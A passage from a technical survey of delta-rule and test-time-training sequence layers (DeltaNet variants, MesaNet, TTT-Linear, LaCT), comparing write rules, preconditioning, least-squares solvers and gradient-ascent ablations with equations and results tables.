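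*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) describes the same update as a preconditioned gradient step. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, here P, to give different directions different step sizes. The summed recall error is steep along directions that many keys share and flat along directions that few keys use, so P makes the steps short along the common directions and long along the rare ones.

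They also proved that linear attention can produce the same outputs. Let G_t = Σ v_i k_iᵀ be the purely additive memory. The least-squares state is G_tP_t, so its output for a query q is

(G_t P_t) q = G_t (P_t q)

One can thus correct either the write key in DeltaNet or the query in linear attention. With the exact matrix P, the additive write loses nothing, because the layer can apply the correction when it reads.

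P_t is not linear in P_{t−1}, so the chunkwise method that made DeltaNet fast does not apply. Faster layers either approximate P or avoid computing it.

### Preconditioning with one number per channel

Tumma and colleagues keep only the diagonal of Σ k_i k_iᵀ, which is a running sum of squared key entries. From this sum they compute one multiplier per key channel:

h_t = α′_t h_{t−1} + β′_t (k_t ⊙ k_t)

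r_t = log h_t − μ

d_t = c^(−r_t / (1 + |r_t|))

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)(d_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ

Here α′ and β′ are a separate decay gate and write strength for the running sum, μ is a learned number, and the last two operations on h apply to each entry. The multipliers lie between 1/c and c. With the chosen c = 1.5, the step is at least two thirds of its normal size for a heavily used channel and at most 1.5 times its normal size for a rarely used one. This correction is mild compared with the exact matrix P, with which a write could leave other keys unaffected.

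Tumma and colleagues supported the diagonal form by examining the keys of a trained DeltaNet, where they found that the main directions of Σ k_i k_iᵀ were fairly close to the coordinate axes. However, their equivalence proof does not hold under the diagonal approximation, and the layer does not reach the least-squares solution.

They also guarantee that no eigenvalue of the transition matrix exceeds 1 in magnitude if c is at most 2. But the layer reads along k and erases along d ⊙ k, and Gated DeltaNet-2 showed that such writes can still enlarge the state when the two directions differ and change over time. The narrow range of the multipliers limits how much any one write can enlarge it.

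Tumma and colleagues added preconditioning to DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA and made no other substantive changes. They trained the smaller models on 15 billion tokens and the larger ones on 50 billion. Each cell gives the result without preconditioning, then the result with it.

| Layer | Parameters | Wikitext perplexity | Common sense | Recall from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 340 million | 29.04 → 29.05 | 47.4 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 23.8 |
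| Gated DeltaNet | 340 million | 27.08 → 26.86 | 48.9 → 50.0 | 24.8 → 26.2 |
| KDA | 340 million | 26.18 → 25.98 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 25.9 → 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 billion | 18.05 → 18.01 | 55.4 → 56.4 | 33.9 → 35.0 |
| KDA | 1 billion | 17.95 → 17.82 | 55.4 → 56.6 | 34.6 → 34.9 |

Recall improved in every case, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, while Wikitext perplexity fell by less than 1% or not at all. Perplexity fell more on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, going from 14.52 to 11.86 for the larger KDA model. Preconditioning slowed training by about 10%. Tumma and colleagues also tried dividing the step size by Longhorn's factor, 1 + β‖k‖², which made the preconditioned layers worse.

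*OSDN* also writes along d ⊙ k but learns the multipliers d by gradient descent while the model reads. Its objective is the relative reduction in recall error that a write achieves on its own pair. After the write, that pair's error is 1 − β⟨d, k²⟩ times what it was, where k² is the vector of squared key entries. The multipliers then change by

d_{t+1} = d_t + η β_t (1 − β_t⟨d_t, k_t²⟩) k_t² / ‖k_t‖²

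with η = 0.003 and limits of 0.5 and 2. This formula does not involve the state or the values, so the model can compute all the multipliers before it makes any writes. The rest of the parallel code stays almost the same.

Under this formula, as long as writes remove less than the full error, the multipliers can only grow, and they grow fastest in the channels that keys use most. Preconditioned DeltaNet instead shortens the steps in those channels. Both layers improve recall despite these opposite adjustments, so their success is not good evidence that either one works by approximating least squares. The objective in *OSDN* also does not account for a write's effect on earlier pairs. The paper proves a bound on the product of the factors by which successive writes reduce their own errors, not on the summed error over all pairs.

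At 340 million parameters, OSDN improved in-context recall by 32% over DeltaNet. A variant that lets the multipliers fade kept a 17% gain and had more stable perplexity on long texts. At 1.3 billion parameters, the measured share of error remaining after a write fell by 39%, from 0.432 to 0.265, but perplexity, common-sense accuracy and long-text scores stayed level with DeltaNet. This is the most direct comparison available between the inner recall loss and the next-token prediction loss.

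### MesaNet: least squares over the whole history

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, go all the way to the least-squares solution. At every token, the layer's output comes from the matrix S that minimizes

½ Σ_{i≤t} ζ_{t,i} ‖Sk_i − v_i‖² + ½ Tr(SΛSᵀ)

The weight ζ_{t,i} is the product of all decay gates since token i, so older pairs count less. Λ is a learned diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, and its term penalizes large entries in S.

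The layer stores two matrices instead of one:

G_t = α_t G_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + β_t k_t k_tᵀ

G is the state of linear attention with a decay gate, and H records which directions the keys have used. (The write strengths β_t also weight the pairs in the sum above.) The minimizer is S = G_t(H_t + Λ)⁻¹, but the layer never computes this matrix. It uses the fact that one can correct the query instead:

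(H_t + Λ) q*_t = q_t

o_t = G_t q*_t

In the three-write example without decay, G is (8, 4), the linear attention state that returned 8 for both keys. With Λ close to zero, the corrected query for a is (0.5, −0.375), and the one for b is (0, 1.25). With these queries, G returns 2.5 for a and 5 for b, matching recursive least squares.

The layer finds q* with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations without inverting the matrix. The initial guess is the query with each entry divided by the matching diagonal entry of H + Λ. The method then takes a series of steps, in directions chosen so that no step undoes the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most d_k steps. Each step multiplies a vector by H. This multiplication is a linear attention computation with keys in place of values, so the layer can reuse fast parallel code.

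MesaNet thus minimizes the recall error without taking any gradient steps on its memory. It updates both matrices only by decay and addition, and does all the optimization on the query, starting over at each token.

This accuracy takes more computation. With n solver steps, the layer needs roughly n times as many operations as linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues trained with n = 30. The second matrix about doubles the state if keys and values have the same length, but this adds less than 1% to the total memory for a model's parameters and states. The layer still generates text about as fast as other recurrent layers, because moving data takes more time than arithmetic during generation.

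When the layer stopped as soon as the remaining error was small enough, it used about 9 steps per query on average instead of 30, without reducing quality. Cutting the number of steps equally everywhere raised the loss, mostly at later tokens. In each layer, one or two of the parallel memories need more steps as the text grows longer, often ones whose contents barely decay.

Tumma and colleagues ran into instability when they trained MesaNet. They suggest the cause may be the gradients for the slow weights. The code computes these gradients as if the solver had found the exact solution, so they are wrong if the solver stops early. Their preconditioned Gated DeltaNet also trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet.

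### Why a better solver still needs forgetting

In the example, least squares returns 2.5 for a because it treats 4 and 1 as equally good measurements of the same quantity. This is sensible for noisy data but wrong for a meeting that has moved to another room. The recall error summed over all pairs does not indicate which value is current, so minimizing it more accurately cannot fix the problem. The delta rule returns the right value for a only because it favors the latest pair.

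Decay supplies the missing information by giving older pairs less weight. If α = 0.5 at the third write, the first two pairs have half the weight of the third, and least squares returns (0.5 × 4 + 1)/1.5 = 2 for a. With α = 0.1, it returns 1.27. It returns 5 for b in both cases.

In Gated DeltaNet, by contrast, the same decay of 0.5 pulled the reading for b down to 1.432, because the gate shrinks the stored values. In MesaNet, decay shrinks G and H together, and the two effects cancel in G(H + Λ)⁻¹ as long as Λ is small compared with H. A pair that nothing contradicts keeps its value until its weight falls to about the size of Λ, and then the reading fades towards zero. MesaNet can therefore discount old evidence without immediately losing facts that are still true.

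The first version of the layer shows how much forgetting matters. This mesa layer, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, computed the exact solution with recursive least squares, one token at a time. Decay made that recursion numerically unstable because it also shrank the regularizing term exponentially, so the layer had to train without forget gates. At about 400 million parameters, it was ten times slower than the later version, which uses an approximate solver with forget gates, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) worse.

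### MesaNet as a language model

Von Oswald and colleagues compared layer types in models with 1 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. All models trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, in sequences of 2,048. One control was a transformer whose attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the training dataset (SlimPajama), average perplexity on six datasets, and accuracy at recall from documents.

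| Model | SlimPajama perplexity | Average perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 10.99 | 14.03 | 39.6 |
| DeltaNet | 11.01 | 14.05 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.89 | 13.87 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | 10.83 | 13.79 | 41.8 |
| Attention over 1,024 tokens | 11.00 | 13.97 | 40.8 |

Gated linear attention is the most useful comparison because it has the same matrix G and the same kinds of gates but no solver. The solver lowered SlimPajama perplexity by 0.16, or 1.5%. MesaNet's gain over Gated DeltaNet, which makes a correction that takes little compute at each write, was only 0.06, or 0.6%. MesaNet also stores the extra matrix H, so some of this gain could come from its larger memory.

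MesaNet improved recall more clearly, scoring 2.3 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. The full transformer scored 52.3, so MesaNet closed about 18% of the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer. On tasks that require unscrambling words after 100 examples, MesaNet scored 10.1%, Gated DeltaNet 8.9% and the transformer 7.0%.

MesaNet matched the full transformer on average perplexity, but the two differed on early and late tokens. Most of the recurrent layers predicted better than the transformer for roughly the first 64 tokens and worse after that. MesaNet stayed ahead past token 512 before falling behind, so a better solver delayed the handicap of a fixed-size memory but did not remove it.

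On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, MesaNet's perplexity was about as good as Gated DeltaNet's, while DeltaNet and the full transformer failed badly. The model whose layers each attend to only the last 1,024 tokens did about as well as MesaNet and sometimes better.

### Where the solver makes a large difference

In Morrill and Zemel's experiments, by contrast, whether the model could do the task at all depended on the write rule. Their system learns by predictive coding, which uses local updates instead of backpropagating through the sequence. The system read a sequence of 256 tokens with repeated elements, stored it in a memory with 256 key dimensions, and then had to reproduce the sequence. Random guessing would get 10% of the tokens right.

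| Write rule | Recall after training |
|---|---|
| Additive | 66% |
| Delta rule, full-strength writes | 26% |
| Recursive least squares | 100% |

Surprisingly, the delta rule did worse than the additive write. The order of recall probably contributes. The system recalls the oldest pair first and uses each recalled token to form the next key, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Later delta-rule writes have also disturbed the oldest pair most. If the keys pointed in random directions, the first value would keep on average only 37% of its weight after 255 further writes at full strength. Recursive least squares protects old and new pairs equally. But no write rule solved the task without training, so even an exact solver depends on slow weights that produce useful keys.

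DeltaNet does much better when ordinary training can adapt the keys to the write rule. On a test with key-value pairs in 512-token sequences, both Morrill and Zemel's system and a DeltaNet trained by backpropagation through the sequence reached 100%. DeltaNet needed 1,024 training sequences and the other system needed 32, in one run each.

This may explain why better optimizers add so little to language models. Training can spread the keys apart, so a better optimizer can help only with the overlap that remains. The slow weights also adapt to the optimizer they train with, and extra inner steps can harm a model trained with fewer.

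Reducing recall error has so far improved retrieval but barely improved prediction. Diagonal preconditioning and MesaNet lowered perplexity on general text by 0 to 1% relative to the corresponding delta-rule layers, and raised recall from documents by roughly 0.3 to 2.3 points. For comparison, adding a decay gate, which discards old pairs, lowered DeltaNet's Wikitext perplexity by much more, 7% in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

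## Test-time training layers: experiments that alter the inner gradient step

Another way to find out what the inner step contributes is to change or disable it and measure how the model's performance changes. Researchers have done this mostly with test-time training layers, a family that includes DeltaNet as a special case. Their results seem to conflict, since some models do equally well when the inner step raises its loss, while others fail completely. Most of the conflict can be explained by which loss the layer uses and whether the slow weights had a chance to adapt to the change.

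### A state that is itself a small model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced layers whose state S holds the weights of a small model f. At each token, the layer takes a gradient step that makes f map the key more accurately to the value, then applies f to the query:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t ∇_S ½‖f(k_t; S_{t−1}) − v_t‖²

o_t = f(q_t; S_t)

The name "test-time training" refers to this inner training, which continues when the finished network is in use. The small model is a matrix in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP. Both versions normalize the small model's output and add the input back to it. In both, the outer loop learns the small model's starting state.

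A test-time training layer is DeltaNet if f is a plain matrix, so that f(k; S) = Sk, and the layer starts from zero and updates at every token. Sun and colleagues prove that the same layer is linear attention if it instead computes every gradient at the zero starting state. TTT-Linear lies between the two. It processes tokens in mini-batches of 16 and computes all the gradients in a mini-batch at the state left by the previous mini-batch, which lets a GPU compute them in parallel.

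In models with 125 million parameters, switching from a single batch step over 2,048 tokens to mini-batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, a larger drop than from any other change Sun and colleagues made. For a plain matrix, the switch would only let earlier writes count when the layer computes a new error. TTT-Linear's normalization complicates this by making the gradient depend on the state in a second way.

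Sun and colleagues also confirmed that the inner loop reduces its loss. Each gradient step lowered the loss on the token it was computed from, and the improvement over the starting state grew as the model processed more tokens. They did not test whether the model's predictions depend on this reduction.

Later designs used more elaborate optimizers. In *Titans* (2025), the memory is a deeper network updated with weight decay and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

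### LaCT and ViTTT

Small mini-batches often use less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, therefore update the state only once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens. Their layer is LaCT, short for large-chunk test-time training. Its state consists of three matrices:

f(x) = S_2 [SiLU(S_1 x) ⊙ (S_3 x)]

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function applied to each entry. The inner loss is the inner-product loss −⟨f(k), v⟩ rather than the recall error. This loss has no minimum, but LaCT rescales its weights to a fixed length after every update. It can also use Muon, an optimizer that sets all singular values of the gradient to approximately 1.

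A chunk update ignores the order of the tokens in the chunk, so LaCT adds softmax attention over a window of nearby tokens. In the language model, each chunk reads the state left by the previous chunk. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the last chunk therefore does not need to write to the state.

ViTTT (Han et al., 2025) applies test-time training to images. It also uses an inner-product loss, and its state combines a gated linear unit with a small convolution. According to *Vision-TTT* (2026), ViTTT takes a batch step, which reduces the method to a variant of gated linear attention.

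### More steps, reversed steps and replaced queries

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein et al., 2026) tests whether LaCT and ViTTT behave like memories that store values under keys. The researchers first gave trained LaCT models extra inner steps at inference. The inner loss fell, but the models became worse at language modeling and at rendering scenes from new viewpoints.

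They then trained models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that each step raised the inner loss. In another experiment, they read the state with keys instead of queries. The table shows results for a language model with 760 million parameters, a view-synthesis model with 114 million and an image classifier with 90 million. PSNR measures image quality in decibels, and higher is better.

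| Inner loop | LaCT, text: perplexity | LaCT, new views: PSNR | ViTTT, images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys replace queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop of a test-time training layer defines a learned way of mixing queries, keys and values, rather than memorizing key-value pairs. In their view, how well the inner loop fits those pairs is irrelevant.

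The extra-step experiment is weak evidence for this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the slow weights had trained with a different number of steps. A lower inner-product loss also need not mean better recall, because the loss keeps falling even when repeated writes overshoot the value. Extra steps can help in other designs. In *GradMem* (2026), a model writes its context into a few memory tokens by gradient descent on a reconstruction loss, and additional write steps improved its retrieval of key-value pairs.

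Reading with keys is not the opposite of retrieval either. When a LaCT language model reads an earlier state with the current key, it can retrieve what previous tokens stored at similar keys. The same change would do more harm in DeltaNet, which writes before it reads. For a key of length 1, the output would be

S_t k_t = (1 − β_t) S_{t−1}k_t + β_t v_t

With β = 1, this is just the current value, so the memory would contribute nothing to the output.

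Liu and colleagues also found that queries and keys in the trained view-synthesis model occupy different regions of the vector space, and argued that the layer therefore cannot retrieve reliably. With a linear memory, however, a query only needs suitable dot products with the keys. MesaNet, for example, is designed to move its queries away from the keys so that it reads more accurately. The objection is stronger for LaCT, because its memory is a nonlinear network, which can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

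The view-synthesis result shows that a layer can store information under gradient ascent. In that model, window attention covers only one image at a time, so content from the input photographs can reach a new view only through the state. Image quality barely changed under ascent, so the state must still have carried that content. This refutes the idea that such a layer must lower its nominal inner loss to store useful information.

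The text result has a different problem. If a language model does equally well without the inner loop, reversing that loop cannot reveal much about it. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, report language-model losses for LaCT with and without its test-time training path, using an attention window of 512 tokens. At 160 million parameters, the model without the path had a slightly lower loss (2.777 vs. 2.798), and at 930 million the losses were equal (2.401).

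### What "a form of linear attention" means

Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Suppose that the last layer of the small model is a matrix S without a bias, so f(x) = S φ(x), where φ stands for the hidden layers. A gradient step then changes S by an outer product:

S_t = S_{t−1} + g_t φ_{t−1}(k_t)ᵀ

Here g_t is minus the step size times the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. Adding up all the steps gives

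o_t = (S_0 + Σ_{i≤t} g_i φ_{i−1}(k_i)ᵀ) φ_t(q_t)

This has the form of linear attention, with g_i as the values, φ_{i−1}(k_i) as the keys and φ_t(q_t) as the query. Momentum only changes the weights of the values in the sum. Because the hidden layers also change during inner training, φ has a subscript and the result is not ordinary linear attention.

Whether the layer corrects its memory depends on g. With the inner-product loss, g_i is η v_i, and the layer only adds values. With the squared error, g_i is η(v_i − S_{i−1}φ_{i−1}(k_i)), which includes the effect of earlier writes, as DeltaNet's pseudo-values do. The theorem applies to both additive memories and DeltaNet, so the linear-attention form does not show whether a layer corrects its memory. It also does not imply that the layer stores nothing, since linear attention is itself an associative memory.

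The theorem led to a useful experiment. Liu and colleagues removed parts of LaCT one after another, retraining the model each time, until only linear attention remained.

| Cumulative change to LaCT | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.43 |
| Update only the last matrix | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 |
| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 |
| Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 |
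| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove Muon | 16.80 |

The final linear attention model was only about 2% worse than the original LaCT. Most of the added components did not improve results on text, and updating fewer weights worked better. Holding the hidden layers fixed and removing the normalization also allowed the updates to run in parallel, which made the layer up to four times as fast at inference.

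Removing Muon hurt performance the most, but Muon also fits the linear-attention form least well. The derivation for LaCT applies Muon to each key-value product separately and adds the results, but Muon acts on the whole accumulated gradient. If a chunk contains the same pair twice, Muon produces one normalized copy of it, whereas the formula gives two. LaCT with Muon is therefore not exactly a sum of independent writes.

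### Why retraining hides the sign of the step

For a linear state and the inner-product loss, gradient ascent gives

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t v_t k_tᵀ

If the state starts at zero, it is the exact negative of the state that descent produces. Changing the sign of W_V, or of the matrix applied to the layer's output, restores the original computation. The slow weights do not have to learn this sign change, because random initialization makes both signs equally likely.

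*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves a version of this symmetry for states with hidden layers. Let f(x) = S h(x; Θ), and let the network multiply the layer's output by a matrix P. Gradient ascent starting from (S_0, Θ_0) with output matrix P produces the same outputs as gradient descent starting from (−S_0, Θ_0) with output matrix −P.

The proof compares the descent and ascent runs step by step. The gradient for S is −v hᵀ, which does not contain S, so steps in opposite directions keep the two S matrices negatives of each other. The gradient for Θ changes sign with S, which cancels the change from descent to ascent, so the hidden weights stay identical in both runs. Changing the sign of P then makes the outputs agree.

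The symmetry requires a last layer without a bias and an optimizer, such as Muon, whose step reverses when the gradient does. In ViTTT, the ascent option reverses the gated unit's update but not the convolution's, so the sign change has to apply only to the gated unit's branch.

Liu and colleagues, like Hu, explain their ascent result by saying that the slow weights absorb the sign. This explanation undermines the experiment as evidence against memory, because a layer trained with ascent can store −v instead of v and reverse the sign when reading. We would therefore expect equal performance whether or not the layer works as a key-value memory.

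### Changing the step in trained models

Hu altered the inner loop of released TTT-Linear models, which use a squared error, while keeping their slow weights fixed. Hu tested them on *War and Peace* in 49 windows of 2,048 tokens, resetting the state for each window.

| Inner loop | 760 million parameters: perplexity | 1.3 billion parameters: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
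| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, size of gradient restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| State frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2595.69 | 1530.27 |

Freezing the state more than quadrupled perplexity, so these models, unlike the LaCT language models, depend heavily on their inner updates. Ascent raised perplexity far more. This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, because their models could adapt to ascent during training. Reversing an inner-product layer's step after training would probably also hurt it, since the rest of the network would then read values with the wrong sign.

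The small cost of removing the prediction term, about 3%, is the most surprising result. In the plain delta rule, this term is −Sk, and without it only the additive write remains. TTT-Linear is different because it applies LayerNorm before measuring the error. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Before the gains and offsets, the result ẑ always has a squared length of d, the number of entries, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the start of training, all gains are 1 and all offsets are 0, so for a target v′ the loss is

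½‖ẑ − v′‖² = ½d + ½‖v′‖² − ⟨ẑ, v′⟩

Only the last term depends on the state. TTT-Linear's squared error therefore starts out as an inner-product loss on a normalized prediction, and the explicit prediction term in its gradient cancels. During training, the gains become unequal and the term reappears. In the three trained models that Hu examined, including one TTT-MLP, the prediction term's length averaged 25% to 32% of the full gradient's.

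The remaining gradient still depends on the memory's prediction. With equal gains, it shrinks to zero when the prediction points in the same direction as the target, so the layer can stop writing a pair it already stores. Removing the prediction term therefore leaves some error correction in place, and the 3% increase may understate what correction contributes.

TTT-Linear also takes much smaller steps than DeltaNet can. In the 760-million-parameter model, the median of β‖k‖² ranged from 0.0014 to 0.042 across layers. Under the plain delta rule, steps of this size would need between 17 and about 500 repeated writes to remove half of an old value, whereas DeltaNet can replace it in one. (LayerNorm changes the actual rate in TTT-Linear.)

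Hu's language-model experiment used only one book, which may have been in the training data, and did not test whether a model can replace an outdated fact. Its changes at inference also measure how much an already trained model relies on a component, and a model retrained without that component could lose less performance.

### Training with each loss and each sign

Tang and colleagues trained models with different inner losses under otherwise equal conditions. At 160 million parameters, validation loss was 3.0380 with the squared error and 3.0383 with the inner-product loss. At 410 million, it was 2.7949 with the squared error and 2.7938 with the inner-product loss. Neither loss was consistently better across repeated runs or at recall from documents. Models that used deeper networks as states did worse than those that used a single matrix. By contrast, adding a decay gate lowered validation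 loss by 0.13 to 0.16.

This is better evidence than the ascent experiment that a squared error can be unnecessary. But these layers process tokens in chunks of 256 and compute every gradient in a chunk at the state from its start, so writes within a chunk cannot correct one another. Large steps can therefore be unstable. If a chunk contains 256 keys of length 1 in 64 dimensions, the eigenvalues of Σ k_i k_iᵀ average 4, but a batch step of size 1 on the squared error is stable only if they are all below 2. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that the squared error worked much better when the learned step sizes started at about 0.001 instead of 1. With such small steps, the two losses produce similar writes until similar keys have come up many times.

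Since DeltaNet takes every gradient at the current state, the comparison by Tang and colleagues doesn't settle whether the squared error matters there.

Hu trained a small model with a plain squared error and per-token updates, which is closer to DeltaNet. The model received 12 labeled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. With a fixed inner step of 0.35, it reached 79.47% accuracy when trained with descent and 70.38% when trained with ascent, averaged over three runs each. The sign of the step therefore mattered even after retraining. But accuracy with ascent was still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the outer loop can make some use of an update that worsens the inner fit.

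The task probably helped by being short. Under gradient ascent, each write multiplies the error on its own key-value pair by 1 + 0.35 = 1.35. Even 12 writes at the same key would multiply that error by only about 37, whereas a text contains thousands of tokens, so the error could grow far more.

### What gradient ascent would do to DeltaNet

Reversing DeltaNet's step gives

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (S_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

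S_t = S_{t−1}(I + β_t k_t k_tᵀ) − β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The slow weights can absorb the minus sign in front of the value, as in linear attention, but not the plus sign in the transition matrix, because reversing the key leaves kkᵀ unchanged and the sigmoid keeps β positive. The eigenvalue along the key becomes 1 + β‖k‖², so each write amplifies the old value at its key instead of reducing it.

In the earlier worked example (writing 4 at a, 5 at b, then 1 at a), ascent turns linear attention's final state from (8, 4) into (−8, −4), and changing the sign restores it. For DeltaNet with β = 1, descent ends at (1, 2.08) and ascent at (−17.88, −5.92), so changing the sign does not restore the state. The memory then returns 17.88 for a and 15.46 for b instead of the correct 1 and 5.

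This growth would be severe over a long text. With β = 0.5 and random keys of length 1 in 128 dimensions, the root-mean-square size of the existing contents would grow about 21,000-fold over 2,048 tokens.

However, a DeltaNet trained with ascent in the inner step would not necessarily fail. Training could make β very small and the values correspondingly large, which brings the transition matrix close to the identity. With β = 0.01 and values 100 times as large, the three writes give (−8.08, −4.02), almost the same as linear attention with ascent. Such a model would probably perform about as well as linear attention, losing the benefit of correction. In Gated DeltaNet, a decay gate below about 0.995 would also offset the average growth in the random-key example, although the layer still could not overwrite old values.

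Even with descent, overwriting works well only when the old and new keys are similar. Hu simulated this by storing two values in turn at noisy copies of the same 128-dimensional key. The score was the retrieved value's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The delta rule at full strength scored 0.999 with identical keys, 0.738 with keys whose dot product was about 0.76, and 0.128 with keys whose dot product was about 0.16. The additive write scored close to zero throughout.

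### Experiments on delta-rule layers themselves

Nobody appears to have published the ascent, extra-step or query-replacement experiments for DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet. Freezing DeltaNet's state would be uninformative because the state starts at zero, so the layer would always output zero.

*WriteSAE* (2026) instead replaces individual writes with learned approximations. In 89.5% of cases in one memory of a Gated DeltaNet model, the approximation changed the model's predictions least, deleting the write changed them more, and a random replacement changed them most. In a memory of a DeltaNet model, this order held in only 17.7% of cases, and the approximation was no better than deletion. The paper attributes this failure to DeltaNet's lack of decay, which leaves the state dominated by accumulated history. These tests show that single writes can have specific effects on predictions in Gated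 DeltaNet, but they do not isolate the effect of the error correction.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues retrained Gated DeltaNet-2 with a purely additive write, keeping the decay, parameter count and state size the same. The erase gate then had nothing to erase, so they applied it to the query instead. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters.

| Test | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
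| Wikitext perplexity | 15.90 | 16.28 |
| Recall from documents | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | 93.0 | 85.4 |
| Identifier in essays, 2,000 tokens | 89.8 | 72.1 |
| One of several needles, 4,000 tokens | 37.8 | 30.9 |

Removing the correction raised perplexity by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on the needle tests by 7 to 18 points. This is stronger evidence that the correction helps than changing a finished model would give, because both models could adapt during training. But Gated DeltaNet-2 does not take an exact gradient step on the recall error, so the experiment is more direct evidence for reading the old value before writing than for gradient descent itself.

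## Attention and recurrent layers trained on regression: gradient descent read from the weights

DeltaNet and the test-time training layers take gradient steps by design. Since 2022, researchers have also found gradient steps in ordinary attention layers trained on small regression problems. In this setting, they can run an unusually direct test by working out which weights an attention layer would need for gradient descent and comparing them with the weights that training produces.

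### Learning a function from examples in the input

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the task in which every input sequence is a new regression problem. A random matrix W*, which the model never sees, turns inputs x into outputs y = W*x. The sequence lists n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) and ends with a test input x, for which the model must predict y. Each example is one token that joins x_i and y_i, and the last token has a zero in place of y.

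Most of the experiments used ten examples, ten input dimensions, one output and no noise, so the examples contained just enough information to determine W*. The outer loop trained the slow weights to reduce the squared error of the final prediction, averaged over many sequences. Because W* changes with every sequence, the slow weights have to contain a method for inferring it from the examples instead of storing W* itself.

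The regression task is closely related to associative memory. If x_i is the key and y_i is the value, the recall error ½‖Sk − v‖² is the error of a linear model S on example i. But in regression the query is a new input, so the memory must also return a sensible value for a key it has never stored.

### Linear attention as one batch step from zero

Consider a linear model W with the squared error

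L(W) = (1/2n) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

Its gradient is (1/n) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ. If W starts at zero, the predictions W x_i vanish, and a batch step of size η gives

W_1 = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

This is a sum of outer products, just like the state of linear attention. A layer with keys x_i, values y_i and the test input x as its query returns

o = (Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ) x = (n/η) W_1 x

Multiplying the output by η/n therefore gives exactly the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step.

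The squared error leads to the same first write as the inner-product loss because, for each example, the two differ only by a constant and ½‖Wx_i‖², whose gradient, W x_i x_iᵀ, is zero at W = 0. The second write would differ. Adding the same outer products again would double W_1, while a second gradient step on the squared error would first subtract the model's current predictions from the targets.

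W_K and W_Q copy the x part of each token and set the rest to zero, W_V copies the y part, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η/n. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues also covers a nonzero starting model W_0. In that case, the values are the errors y_i − W_0 x_i with their sign flipped, and the network reverses the sign at the end.

The attention layer updates every token, including the examples. After the first step, token i holds the residual y_i − W_1 x_i in place of y_i. A second such layer then sums (y_i − W_1 x_i) x_iᵀ over the examples, which gives the next batch gradient step, so k layers can take k steps. Stacked attention layers can therefore subtract their predictions from one layer to the next, whereas DeltaNet subtracts its predictions from one token to the next.

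Take two examples with the keys from before, y = 4 at a = (1, 0) and y = 5 at b = (0.6, 0.8), and let η = 1. The first layer's model is ½(4a + 5b) = (3.5, 2), which predicts 3.5 and 3.7, leaving residuals of 0.5 and 1.3. The second layer also only adds outer products, but it reduces the errors because it uses the residuals in place of the targets. It adds ½(0.5a + 1.3b) = (0.64, 0.52), and the new model predicts 4.14 and 4.5.

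### Comparing trained weights with the construction

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer from small random weights. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 problems.

On 10,000 further problems, they compared the two layers' predictions and their sensitivities (the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the test input). A single linear-attention layer predicts W x for some matrix W that depends on the examples, so its sensitivity is W, the linear model it has inferred. Matching sensitivities are therefore stronger evidence than matching predictions at one test input. After training, the two layers had identical losses, and their inferred models were almost perfectly aligned.

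Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights, because different weights could lead to similar predictions on familiar problems. The layer's output depends on only two matrix products, that of the key and query matrices and that of the output and value matrices. Multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this scaling, they found that the trained products visibly matched the construction. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones had the same loss as both.

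When the inputs were larger than in training, the learned step size became too large, and the losses of the two layers rose together. When von Oswald and colleagues applied each layer 50 times in a row, scaling each update by 0.75, both losses fell at the same rate, although neither layer had been trained for repeated use.

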